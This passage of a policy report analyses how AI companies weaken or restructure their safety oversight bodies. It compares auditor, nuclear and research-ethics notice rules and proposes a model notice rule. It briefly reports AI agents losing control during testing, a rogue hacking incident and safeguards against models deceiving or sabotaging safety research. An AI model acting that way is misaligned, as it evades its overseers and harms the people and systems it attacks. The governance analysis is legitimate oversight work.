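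The notice period is 28 clear days, which exclude both the day of the notice and the day of the meeting. If a shareholder gives notice on 1 March 2027, the meeting can normally take place on 30 March at the earliest. However, if the directors call the meeting after receiving the notice and choose an earlier date, the notice is still valid under the act. This stops directors from blocking a shareholder's resolution by hurrying the meeting, but it also lets directors who favour the removal shorten the wait. Anyone drafting a standstill period for AI oversight bodies would need to watch for similar exceptions.

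British law also lets shareholders act on what they learn. If a company removes its auditor over a disagreement about accounting treatments or audit procedures, shareholders can ask a court for a remedy on the ground that the removal unfairly harmed their interests. Notice to a California or Delaware attorney general about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gives no such specific ground for a lawsuit.

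A right to make a statement would have been useful in several of the AI cases. In the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team, a short statement from its head, Dylan Scandinaro, could have settled whether he still had a team and what he thought of the new arrangement. The right puts little burden on the company, and the departing overseer can't use it to block the change.

Safety employees are in a weaker position than auditors, though. An audit firm has other clients and professional duties that its client can't waive. An employee may own valuable shares in the company and need a reference from it. An auditor's refusal to comment could therefore be a warning sign, while a safety employee's could mean very little. The right would work best for directors, trustees and outside advisers, who depend less on the company for their living.

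If a parent company owns all the shares of a British subsidiary and wants to remove the subsidiary's auditor, the auditor's statement goes to that same parent. An auditor that thinks shareholders or creditors should know why it left must generally also send its reasons to the public register of companies. An AI rule would need a similar way to inform the public. It might also need to limit the disclosure of dangerous technical details, much as British law lets a court stop an auditor from using its statement to spread defamatory material.

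### When does a change reduce commitments?

The nuclear rule provides a test for telling a weakening from ordinary reorganisation, which a general duty to report "material" changes does not. eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, the US government's online text of the rules, lets a plant change its quality assurance programme without prior approval if the change "does not reduce the commitments" that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has accepted. The plant only has to include the change in its later updates to the NRC. If the change does reduce commitments, the plant must submit it and wait for approval.

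The line used to be vaguer. In 1995 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to let plants make a broader range of changes by themselves, as the NRC (1999) recounted when it amended the rule. The NRC responded by listing six kinds of change that it considered administrative and routine. In addition to corrections and clarifications, a plant can make these changes without counting them as reductions:

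- adopting a newer quality standard that the NRC has approved;
- using an alternative or exception that the NRC has already approved, if the reasons for it apply to the plant;
- replacing specific job titles with generic ones that make the job clear;
- replacing a detailed organisation chart with a generic one or a description;
- deleting text that repeats guides or standards the plant is already committed to follow;
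- reorganising staff, if those who check quality keep enough authority and independence, including from cost and schedule pressures.

These categories suit AI companies well. OpenAI took the Preparedness team's name out of its framework in April 2025. Under the test used in nuclear regulation, it could have replaced the name with a generic title if that title clearly identified the same job. But OpenAI also dropped the team's written duties, and it would have had to show that the remaining text still committed the company to them.

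The last item would be the most valuable for AI. A nuclear plant would need approval for a change like OpenAI's July 2026 merger of safety and research unless it ensured that its quality staff stayed independent enough of cost and schedule. OpenAI might have been able to show similar independence, for example by letting safety staff appeal to the board against a research manager's decision. Under the nuclear approach, the company could still reorganise freely, but it would have to preserve the authority that made its safety staff useful.

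The rule also works for revisions that weaken some promises and strengthen others. Any reduction seems to require approval, but the plant's operator can then argue that the revised programme as a whole still meets the NRC's criteria. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would have had to submit version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy for approval because it dropped the pledge to pause. The company could then have argued that regular risk reports made the new version at least as good. The review could have started without agreement on whether the new version was an improvement overall.

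The plant must send the NRC a letter that identifies the change, gives the reason for it and explains why the programme still complies. The change counts as accepted when the NRC sends an acceptance letter or 60 days after the plant submits the change, whichever comes first. A plant that submits a reduction on 1 March 2027 and hears nothing can make it on 30 April. In the report's terms, this rule lies between advance notice and an approval requirement, because the NRC can refuse the change but must do so within the 60 days.

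The NRC is stricter about some other changes. A plant that wants to make its security plan or emergency plan less effective must apply to amend its licence, and those provisions do not treat the NRC's silence as acceptance. For organisations that handle the transport of radioactive material, the NRC's *Changes to quality assurance program* forbids reducing quality commitments before the NRC approves the reduction. The NRC therefore chose the 60-day rule specifically for one programme, and has repeated it in its newer reactor rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information*.

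Acceptance by silence protects companies from a slow regulator, but it also relies on the regulator being able to evaluate proposals in time. The NRC has engineers who have reviewed quality assurance programmes for decades. A state attorney general with few technical staff might let 60 days pass because nobody in the office understood what an AI company was proposing, and the change would still count as accepted.

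The most serious difference between nuclear plants and AI companies is that no regulator has accepted the mandates of most AI oversight bodies. The NRC sets criteria for quality assurance and accepts each plant's programme, so it is clear which commitments a later change might reduce. Under a similar rule for AI, a company that promised a lot would face more restrictions than a rival that made vague commitments or none. The plant's operator also makes the first decision about whether a change is a reduction. That is tolerable because inspectors can compare the programme with what happens at the site, but AI companies rarely face such inspections.

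Even this established system may loosen. On 1 July 2026 the NRC announced a large set of proposed changes, including a streamlined alternative to its quality assurance criteria. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) summarises 17 key provisions and does not describe any of them as altering the test for reduced commitments. But a plant that adopted less demanding criteria might find it easier to argue that a weaker programme still complied.

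### Closing a research ethics board

An institutional review board is a committee that reviews research on people and can refuse to approve it. Boards that review research funded by the US health department, HHS, must register with the department's Office for Human Research Protections. eCFR's *When must IRB registration information be renewed or updated?* requires a board to renew its registration every three years and report a new chair or contact person within 90 days. The rule's full text, reproduced in FindLaw's *When must IRB registration information be renewed or updated?*, requires an institution that disbands a board to report this in writing within 30 days after the board permanently stops reviewing HHS research.

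A separate set of rules covers research regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Michigan State University gives its staff 30 days to report certain changes in the boards that review this research. The FDA's rule sets the same deadline when a board decides to review new types of product or to stop reviewing FDA-regulated studies. The FDA therefore learns about some changes to what a board does, as well as about its closure.

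An institution can close its ethics board and tell the government weeks later, without giving a reason. But its covered research still needs a board's approval, and its officials can't approve a study that the board has rejected. Because these other rules protect the people in the studies, the report mainly keeps the register accurate. A law for AI companies that copied the 30-day report but not the requirement for a board would leave out the more important protection.

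Even in medical research, requiring an institutional review board (IRB) doesn't guarantee a good one. A sponsor whose study one board has rejected may be able to take it to another, which critics call IRB shopping. In 2002 the FDA considered making sponsors tell each new board about earlier reviews, but dropped the idea in 2006. An AI company required to have a safety reviewer could similarly replace a strict one with a lenient one.

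The register is easier to copy than the rest of the system. Anyone can search it for a board. When boards register, they also report roughly how many full-time staff support their administration, so the department can see a large cut at the next renewal, though that may be three years away. A public register of AI oversight bodies with a similar entry for staff would have helped show whether OpenAI's Preparedness team still existed. It would reveal little about the team's influence, such as whether anyone followed its advice.

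### Does this kind of disclosure change anything?

The best evidence concerns Form 8-K. In *The 8-K Trading Gap* (2015), Alma Cohen, Robert Jackson and Joshua Mitts studied more than 15,000 of these reports. When company insiders traded shares after an event but before the company reported it, their trades beat the return predicted by general market movements by an average of 0.42 percentage points. For open-market purchases, which were less common, the average advantage was 1.63 points, or $1,630 on a purchase of $100,000.

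The study suggests that the reports do inform investors, because insiders would gain little from knowing the contents early if the reports contained nothing new. It also shows that insiders can profit from a delay of just four business days. But the sample included many kinds of event, such as large contracts, so the averages don't measure how much investors care about a new auditor or a departing director. And the study measured trading profits, which can't show whether companies treat their watchdogs better because they have to report on them.

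After Enron collapsed, Congress required companies to disclose waivers of their ethics codes. Enron's board had set aside its code so that the finance chief could run partnerships that did business with the company. In *Placebo Ethics* (2010), Usha Rodrigues and Mike Stegemoller compared companies' prompt reports of waivers with the transactions with insiders that they later disclosed in annual filings. They found that companies rarely reported waivers, even when they had transactions that an ethics code might be expected to forbid. A company can write its code to allow such transactions with approval, which leaves no waiver to report.

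AI companies could avoid a disclosure rule in the same way. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can already make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group, so they could bypass it without changing or waiving anything. The nuclear rule is less vulnerable because the NRC can object to such a clause before it accepts the programme. A disclosure rule for AI companies would at least need a minimum standard for how clearly they describe their oversight bodies.

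## How do unannounced changes come to light, and what follows?

Outsiders often learn of an unannounced change only because someone happens to compare two versions of a document or an employee decides to talk. A company that hid the change could face claims under several laws. But as of early December 2026, no AI company appears to have paid a penalty for failing to disclose a change to an oversight body.

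### Comparing published texts

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, checks AI companies' websites for changes to their safety policies. In March 2025 it pointed out that Anthropic had deleted its 2023 voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House from its transparency page. Anthropic answered that it still stood by the commitments and would add a section to the page to avoid confusion. METR keeps a public collection of developers' safety policies, so anyone can compare the texts.

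Trackers can catch almost any edit to a public page, but an edit doesn't show whether anything has changed inside the company. Anthropic's deletion, for example, may have changed only a web page. Trackers also can't monitor private documents, which include some of the most important mandates, such as the 2024 resolution that sets out the SSC's powers and the agreement that governs Anthropic's trust. In the earlier illustration, the chance of discovery, p, would be close to 1 for an edit to a public policy and far lower for an edit to one of these documents. A company that might one day want to hide a change therefore has a reason to keep its mandates private.

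### Employees and the press

Employees can see changes that a company never posts on its website. Most of what the public knows about the end of OpenAI's safety teams came from employees, directly or through reporters. Their accounts are often incomplete, though, and the press report on Preparedness left it unclear whether a team remained.

Companies can also discourage employees from talking. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and its documents let it cancel their vested shares if they refused. The public learned of this only when Vox reported it. OpenAI then said that it had never cancelled anyone's shares and would release former employees from the promise.

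SB 53 now protects some of these people. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), it applies to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting, or retaliate against them for reporting, that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the reporting employee monthly updates on the investigation.

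This helps someone who reports a weakened committee only if they have reasonable cause to believe the report reveals such a danger or a violation. Suppose a company's framework describes its committee's power to halt releases, and the board removes that power on 1 March. An employee who tells the attorney general on 5 March may not be reporting a violation, because the company has until 31 March to publish the change. Unless the company has already misled the public, the employee would have to argue that losing the power creates a catastrophic danger, which is hard if no dangerous model is close to release. These provisions don't protect an employee who goes to a journalist, whatever the date.

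### Filings, trials and subpoenas

A tax return revealed that OpenAI's nonprofit had dropped "safely" from its mission statement. American charities must also use the return to report significant changes to their governing documents, but this covers only charters and bylaws, not policies that the board sets elsewhere. The SSC's powers come from a board resolution, so OpenAI probably wouldn't have to report a change to those powers on its return. Changes that must be reported can still take a long time to appear, because a charity that uses the calendar year can file its 2027 return as late as 15 November 2028, 22 months after a change made in January 2027.

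Securities filings contain more detail, at least when a company is preparing to sell shares. Anthropic disclosed in its registration statement that the LTBT would need a committee's consent to fill one of its four board seats.

A trial can reveal facts that no filing covers. Musk's case against Altman produced Zico Kolter's testimony about the SSC's delays and exposed the private financial interests of some of OpenAI's directors. *OpenAI Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, which OpenAI signed about two months after the California MOU. Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras. The website calls this part of a pattern of self-dealing. The holdings alone don't prove such a pattern, but they are relevant to how independent OpenAI's overseers are, and comparing versions of the company's policies would never have revealed them.

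But none of this comes out in court unless someone has grounds to sue, and lawyers ask about what helps their case. Kolter testified in May 2026, so the trial couldn't reveal the changes to OpenAI's safety teams that summer.

An attorney general can demand documents before filing a suit. In its November 2026 complaint, the California Attorney General's office states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The public had known about only a handful of incidents. But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).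 If that is true, even a subpoena may not get investigators the full record unless a court enforces it.

### Who can sue, and for what?

| Law or agreement | Who may sue | What they must prove | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | The company failed to publish a required document, made a false or misleading statement, or broke its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
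| California MOU | California's attorney general | OpenAI broke a term, such as the duty to give notice of changes to the SSC's authority | Probably a court order to comply |
| California's unfair-competition law | The attorney general and some local prosecutors; people who lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | Court orders and restitution; up to $2,500 per violation in cases that public officials bring |
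| Federal Trade Commission Act | The FTC | An unfair practice, or a misleading claim that would affect consumers' choices | An order to stop; fines mainly for breaking an existing order or rule |
| Federal securities law | The SEC; investors who bought or sold shares | A false or misleading statement that would matter to investors and, in most fraud cases, intent or recklessness | Damages for investors; penalties and court orders for the SEC |

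SB 53 penalties and the California MOU both depend on a single official, Attorney General Rob Bonta. If he is busy or unconvinced, outsiders can only petition him. While Musk's lawsuit was producing new evidence, the coalition EyesOnOpenAI sent Bonta a letter, and a director of one of its member groups said Bonta needed to "step in and revisit his agreement with OpenAI". If OpenAI reduced the SSC's authority without notice, Bonta could sue over the breach. He would probably ask the court to restore that authority rather than award damages, since nobody could put a price on its loss.

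Unfair-competition law has more possible plaintiffs, and its penalties are small but can add up, depending on how the court counts violations. If a company repeated a false claim about its safety committee in 20 blog posts, and each post counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $50,000. If the court instead counted each of 100,000 paying customers who relied on the claim, the maximum would be $250 million, far more than SB 53 allows for a single violation.

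Such a case usually needs a misleading statement, so a company that had never mentioned its committee would be much harder to sue.

Florida made a broader argument in June 2026, when it sued OpenAI and Altman for marketing ChatGPT while "suppressing internal safety warnings" (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The complaint has ten counts and asks for up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Florida is mainly concerned with harm to ChatGPT's users, including children. But if a court accepted that suppressing internal warnings can be part of deceiving the public, a company could be liable for silencing its safety staff even if it never amended their mandate.

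Investors can sue a listed company over what it tells the market, but two court decisions would make a claim about an oversight body difficult. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that pure silence isn't fraud under the main anti-fraud rule, although a misleading half-truth can be. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard's ethics code had misled shareholders about its chief executive, who had broken it. The court treated the code as a statement of aspirations. A claim based on a general promise of strong safety governance would probably fail for the same reason, but a specific statement that a committee must approve every release would be a better basis.

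Investors would also have to show that they lost money when the truth came out. If traders expected a weaker committee to mean faster releases, the share price might rise instead.

### The claim about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that OpenAI had violated SB 53 came about five weeks after the act took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers both sides. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the company's first to reach the High level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, which would have broken the company's own framework and therefore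 the law.

OpenAI replied that it hadn't needed the safeguards. It interprets the framework as requiring them only if a model with High hacking ability can also work independently for long periods. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests had found no such ability to work independently, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on proxies.

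The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company couldn't be sure the new one fell short. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, one of the people behind Not For Private Gain, didn't think the text was ambiguous.

Outsiders could examine this case more easily than most because both sides had the same public text, but they couldn't check the most important step, the Safety Advisory Group's judgement about autonomy. It's also unclear whether OpenAI clarified its rule or changed it. If it changed the rule, SB 53 required it to publish the change within 30 days, and a passage in a model's safety report might not meet that requirement. OpenAI hasn't added the clarification to the Preparedness Framework.

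The attorney general's office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. It doesn't appear to have announced any action over the model since. A similar claim about a new model would probably depend on OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework.

### What are California and the FTC investigating?

In September 2026, California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena. His office's release, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), describes the subject as "cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its AI models" and doesn't mention changes to committees, safety teams or their mandates. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company looked forward to giving Bonta information and had already strengthened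 its safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

The lawsuit that followed in November claims unfair competition and public nuisance. It does not claim a breach of SB 53, but unfair-competition law covers "unlawful" practices, so such a breach could be raised under that claim. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments when it had "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he wants the court to make OpenAI adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

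Pusateri replied that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and to a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. No court appears to have ruled on either claim by early December.

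Governance changes could still come up as evidence. Bonta blames the attack on an "internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, and on testing "without proper oversight". To prove this, his lawyers might ask who decided not to run monitors on the tests, whether anyone warned the SSC, and why OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in July. OpenAI would probably have to produce any documents the court found relevant, though it could ask the judge to keep some of them confidential.

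The FTC's inquiry covers more companies. A senior official described it as an industry-wide investigation of the dangers that AI labs' technology poses to consumers, according to Reuters' *California attorney general issues investigative subpoena to OpenAI*. *OpenAI Report Card* says the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands on 14 October for documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. A demand about safeguards might cover the people who review releases, but nothing public shows that the FTC has asked about changes to oversight bodies. It doesn't appear to have brought charges against either company over these matters.

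Ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine Altman's outside business interests before OpenAI's stock-market listing, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Their letter concerns conflicts of interest, which the SEC could investigate without examining how the company has changed its safety committees.

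## What would a workable notice rule say?

The rule proposed here would require a company to publish routine changes to its oversight bodies after making them, give 30 days' notice before weakening a body, and get approval before removing a power to halt a model. It combines existing rules with proposals about related problems. No legislature, regulator or company has proposed it, and its numbers are illustrative.

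The rule would apply to the large frontier developers that California's SB 53 covers. It would cover any body that can stop or delay a model's training or release, any body whose assessment the company's leaders must receive before they decide, and any body the company has publicly described as a check on its AI work. Pure research teams, such as OpenAI's Superalignment team, would usually fall outside it. That leaves a real gap, but covering every team that studies safety would make ordinary research management a regulated activity.

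### A register comes first

Nobody can tell whether a company has weakened a committee without knowing what the committee could do before. Even the membership of a company's main board can be hard to establish. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, pieced together the history of OpenAI's directors from tax returns, blog posts and social media. In March 2019, an OpenAI blog post listed Shivon Zilis as a director but not Sue Yoon, while a new company homepage put up the same day listed Yoon but not Zilis.

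Under the model rule, each company would keep a public register of its oversight bodies, much as the American government keeps one of research ethics boards. Every entry would answer the same questions:

- Can the body stop a release or a training run, and who can overrule it?
- Which models and risks does it review?
- Who appoints and removes its members, and which seats are empty?
- Whom does it report to, and what information can it demand?
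- How many full-time staff and how much money does it have?

The questions are fixed because companies would otherwise write vague entries. A company can describe a committee as an "appropriate governance function", but that phrase doesn't answer whether the committee can stop a release. The answers can be short. OpenAI needs only two sentences to explain how its Safety Advisory Group, its leaders and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) divide responsibility for safeguards, and Stelling and colleagues scored that account of its governance at 75%. A register entry would add each body's members, staff and access to information.

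Not For Private Gain (2026) calls for OpenAI to publish specific figures for the SSC's resources, so the public can track them from year to year. Companies might object that team sizes reveal their plans to competitors. In that case, they could publish staff numbers in bands and give the regulator exact figures. Bands hide some cuts, since a team that shrinks from 19 people to 11 has lost 42% of its staff but stays in a band of 10 to 20, but the company would still have to give notice of the cut.

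### Which changes are material?

The test comes from the nuclear rule on reduced commitments. A change is material if it reduces what the body can do or see, or makes it less independent of the people whose work it checks. The company can't skip notice by arguing that the new arrangement is better overall, though it can make that argument in the notice. Corrections, new job titles and name changes alone would only require updating the register.

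A general test leaves room for dispute, so the rule would also set thresholds.

| Change | When it counts as material | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolution | Always | Give notice; get approval if the body can halt a model |
| Scope | A risk or a type of model leaves the mandate | Give notice |
| Powers | A power shrinks, or someone gains the right to overrule it | Give notice; get approval if it is the power to halt a model |
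| Membership | The company removes a member early, or replaces a quarter of the members within 12 months | Give notice |
| Reporting line | The body starts reporting to someone who runs research, products or sales | Give notice |
| Staff and access | Staff or budget falls by 25% within 12 months, or the body loses access to a system or type of document | Give notice |
| Move to another entity | The body becomes answerable to different directors | Give notice; get approval if the body can halt a model |

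The 25% figure is a compromise. A 10% threshold would require notice whenever a team of ten lost one post, while a 50% threshold would let a company remove nearly half a team without notice. The 12-month window stops a company from avoiding notice by making the cut in small steps. If a team of 20 loses two posts in each of three successive quarters, no single step reaches 25%, but the third takes the total to 30%, so the company must give notice before making it. For very small teams, the threshold would apply only once at least three posts had gone.

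A company can't give advance notice of resignations it doesn't expect, so if these take the loss past 25%, it would have 30 days to publish the new figure. If the rule had treated the roughly 30 OpenAI safety staff in Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate as one body, OpenAI would have had to publish after the eighth departure.

The membership threshold rises with the size of the body. The ethics boards that Schuett and colleagues list had 8 to 22 members, so a company would have to give notice before replacing two members of the smallest board or six of the largest.

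A notice rule would probably not overwhelm the recipient with trivial notices. Public information suggests that OpenAI would have owed three advance notices between January 2025 and August 2026: one for the mandates that the April 2025 framework narrowed, one for the July 2026 merger of reporting lines, and one for the division of the Preparedness team's work soon afterwards. OpenAI probably made other changes that never became public, but even five times as many notices would have averaged fewer than one a month.

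### After, before, or only with consent

Companies would publish routine changes and improvements within 30 days after making them, the deadline that California, New York and Illinois already use for changes to frameworks. A board could therefore give its safety committee new powers the day after an accident. Listed companies report some governance changes within four business days, but applying that deadline to changes that don't weaken oversight would add costs and little protection.

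A company would have to give notice 30 days before weakening an oversight body. That is longer than the 21 days in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI and much shorter than the 60 days a nuclear regulator has to respond. The recipient needs time to read the notice, ask questions and perhaps find an expert, but a longer wait would prolong arrangements that the company may have good reason to change.

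A company would need the regulator's approval only for a change that took away an oversight body's power to halt a model's training or release. The objection that outsiders shouldn't manage a private company is strongest here, so the regulator could refuse only if the company hadn't shown that another body, equally independent of management, would hold the same power. The regulator wouldn't judge whether a model was safe or whether the new structure was efficient. If it didn't respond within 60 days, the change would count as approved, as in the nuclear rule.

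A company might still weaken a committee just as the committee was about to object to a model. The rule would keep the old mandate in force for any model already under review. This provision doesn't come from any of the existing rules. A committee could prolong a review to protect its own position, so the old mandate would lapse after 90 days.

### Who gets the notice, and what it contains

A workable rule would require the company to tell the body's members about a proposed change first, with more warning than Axon gave its ethics board about the drones. The company would then send the full notice to a regulator and publish a version the same day, which OpenAI's agreement with California does not require.

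New York's new office for frontier developers or a state attorney general could plausibly serve as the regulator. Either may lack technical staff, so the company would pay for outside experts, as OpenAI must when it sends certain notices to California. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a central organisation could oversee the ethics boards of many companies. It could build more expertise than a small state office, but the companies might gain influence over it if they funded it.

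The notice would describe the change, give the reasons, and name the person or body taking over each task. It would also include staff and budget figures from before and after the change, and list any models under review. As in the California agreement, the notice period wouldn't start until the notice was complete.

Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can withhold information from its ethics board or hide what matters in long documents. Regulators face the same risk, so the notice's summary should have a page limit. Two pages would usually be enough, with supporting papers attached.

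The body's members would have ten days to add a statement, following the British rule that lets an auditor respond to a proposed removal. The company would have to publish the statement unedited with the notice. Members who are employees may fear for their jobs, so they could send their statements to the regulator alone, although that would help the regulator but not the public.

A notice rule can protect trade secrets. Disclosing that a committee can no longer delay a release reveals nothing about how a model works. Only the regulator would receive the list of models under review, because it might reveal an unannounced product. The company could black out other sensitive details in the published version if it gave a reason, and the regulator would see the full text.

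### Emergencies, evasion and penalties

Sometimes a company can't wait 30 days, for instance when it suspects a committee member of stealing model weights. It could then act at once but would have to tell the regulator why within two business days. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the company had filed an ordinary notice by then. A competitor's product launch wouldn't count as an emergency, and a company couldn't use the exception to dissolve a body or reduce its powers.

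Meta's Oversight Board has a similar scale for its own meetings. Schuett and colleagues report that members normally get at least eight weeks' written notice of an in-person meeting and two days' notice of a remote one, though the two-day rule does not apply in an imminent emergency.

Companies might also try to avoid the rule when there is no emergency. To prevent this, the rule would define an oversight body by its work, whatever its name. Dividing that work among several groups would count as dissolving the body unless one successor kept all of it. A seat left empty for 90 days would count as a change of membership. Leaders who made a decision without a review required by the register would have to say so publicly within 30 days, much as listed companies disclose waivers of their ethics codes.

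None of this stops a company from keeping a committee that meets but changes nothing. A yearly entry in the register could show how many models the body reviewed, how many delays it requested, and how often leaders overruled it or refused it information. Zico Kolter gave a figure of this kind in his testimony about the SSC. Such figures can be ambiguous, because a committee that never requests a delay may have reviewed only safe models or may be too timid to object. Outside auditors, such as those Illinois will require, could ask the members which explanation is correct.

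If a company failed to give valid notice, the old mandate would remain in force. British law treats the removal of an auditor in much the same way. Only the attempted change to the body would be void, because undoing sales to customers who knew nothing of the breach would cause needless trouble.

There would also be a penalty of $1 million for each day of concealment, up to 3% of annual revenue, a percentage borrowed from the European Union's AI Act. With a daily penalty *D*, *n* days of concealment, annual revenue *R* and a chance *p* of discovery, the expected penalty is

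p × min(nD, 0.03R).

Suppose a company with revenue of $50 billion hides a change for 200 days and the chance of discovery is 0.2. The expected penalty is 0.2 × $200 million = $40 million, compared with at most $200,000 under SB 53 if the whole delay counts as one violation. A company with revenue of $500 million would reach its cap of $15 million after 15 days, so its expected penalty would be $3 million. A daily penalty also gives a company a reason to disclose the change early, at least until it reaches the cap.

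### Six hard cases

A company might split up a team of 12 that writes one overall risk assessment for each model, moving four people to each of three groups that cover biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Nobody would lose a job, and all three groups would report to the same head of safety. The company might then insist that the team still exists, as OpenAI did in the dispute over Preparedness.

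Under the model rule, this is a dissolution because no single body still has the job of writing the overall assessment, so the company must give 30 days' notice. The company could avoid dissolution by keeping a smaller central team with that job, but it would still have to give notice of the cut if more than a quarter of the staff left the team.

A company might move its oversight committee to a subsidiary without changing the committee's members or written powers. Different directors could then overrule the committee or replace its members. If the committee can halt a release, the company needs the regulator's approval for the move. The company may argue that the subsidiary's directors know more about the models because the subsidiary builds them. The regulator could accept the move if the parent company kept the right to appoint and remove the committee's members.

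A move in the opposite direction, from a for-profit subsidiary to a nonprofit parent, would usually strengthen the committee, and publishing the change afterwards would be enough. Some moves will strengthen the committee in some ways and weaken it in others. A company that isn't sure can file a notice and wait a month, which removes the risk of a penalty.

If two members of a five-person committee resign on 1 March 2027 and the company hasn't replaced them by 30 May, the vacancies count as a change of membership. The company must then publish an explanation and say who is responsible for finding successors.

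Even a few vacancies can change the outcome of a vote. According to Fan and Nguyen, OpenAI reported nine voting directors at the end of 2022, and three left between March and July 2023. That November, four of the remaining six dismissed Sam Altman, but four votes would not have been a majority of nine. Vacancies can therefore help people who want to restrain managers as well as people who don't.

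Schuett and colleagues point out that a high quorum, the minimum number of members needed for a vote, can leave a board unable to act. If a committee with the power to halt releases lost its quorum, the model rule would delay for up to 60 days any release that needed the committee's review. The remaining members could appoint a temporary replacement during that time. Without the 60-day limit, members could block a product indefinitely by resigning.

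An empty seat is not always the company's fault. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to fill the board seat that fell vacant in May 2026, so its trustees would have had to explain the vacancy.

Cutting a team's budget from $8 million to $4 million crosses the 25% threshold. If the company instead kept the budget at $8 million but doubled the number of models the team reviewed from four to eight, spending per model would fall from $2 million to $1 million. That would be harder to object to, because the company would have no budget cut to report.

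The rule wouldn't require notice when an oversight body's budget per model falls. Better automated tests may have made each review cheaper, and tying budgets to the number of models would give regulators a say in routine spending. But anyone could work out the drop from the register and ask about it.

Money paid in advance, as Meta does for its Oversight Board, gives stronger protection than either notice or a register.

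A notice rule that covered only amendments would miss a narrower framework published alongside an existing one. OpenAI published such a framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. Not For Private Gain argues that this casts doubt on OpenAI's commitment to promises that appear only in the older Preparedness Framework.

The register would contain one mandate for each body, even if the company had several policies. If two policies described a power differently, the stronger description would apply until the company corrected the register, and choosing the weaker one would require notice. This could be hard on a company that had merely written two documents for different legal systems. It would have 30 days to explain the difference without penalty, but it couldn't keep both versions and decide later which one it had meant.

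**The urgent removal of a member for misconduct.** On Monday 1 March 2027 a company suspends a member of its safety committee whom it suspects of leaking confidential files. It must tell the regulator by Wednesday. The remaining members choose a temporary replacement, so managers can't use the suspension to put an ally on the committee. On 31 March the member returns unless the company has filed an ordinary notice of removal, in which case the suspension continues until the 30-day notice period ends.

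Even if the rule allowed removal only for the special reasons that Schuett and colleagues recommend, the company might call an act a leak while the member calls it reporting a danger to the authorities. OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed in autumn 2026 had a similar disagreement.

An outside lawyer approved by the regulator would therefore review the evidence within 60 days. At first, the public would learn only that the company had suspended someone, because publishing an unproven accusation could ruin an innocent person's reputation. If the lawyer found that the company had suspended the member because of their safety decisions, the member would get the seat back.

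### Does the rule need a duty to have a body?

A company could comply with everything described so far by having no oversight body. Fan and Nguyen would close that gap by amending state corporate law to require AI startups to have a board committee on AI safety. Their proposal draws on case studies of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose unusual structures they think have failed to prevent familiar boardroom conflicts.

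The committee would have three members, all independent directors with expertise in AI safety. It would track the technology's risks with help from internal and outside experts, recommend a compliance framework to the full board, and require regular audits. Fan and Nguyen model it on the audit, nominating and compensation committees of listed companies. They accept that it would cost startups money they would rather spend building models, but think the danger justifies the expense.

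Fan and Nguyen's comparison with listed companies is helpful, but the federal provision they cite only requires companies to state whether they have these committees. The requirement to have them comes mainly from stock-exchange rules. Together, these rules let investors see who is on a committee that the company isn't free to abolish. Their description of the safety committee includes no comparable rule on notice, removal or dissolution. A startup could replace all three members whenever they became inconvenient and still have the committee the law required.

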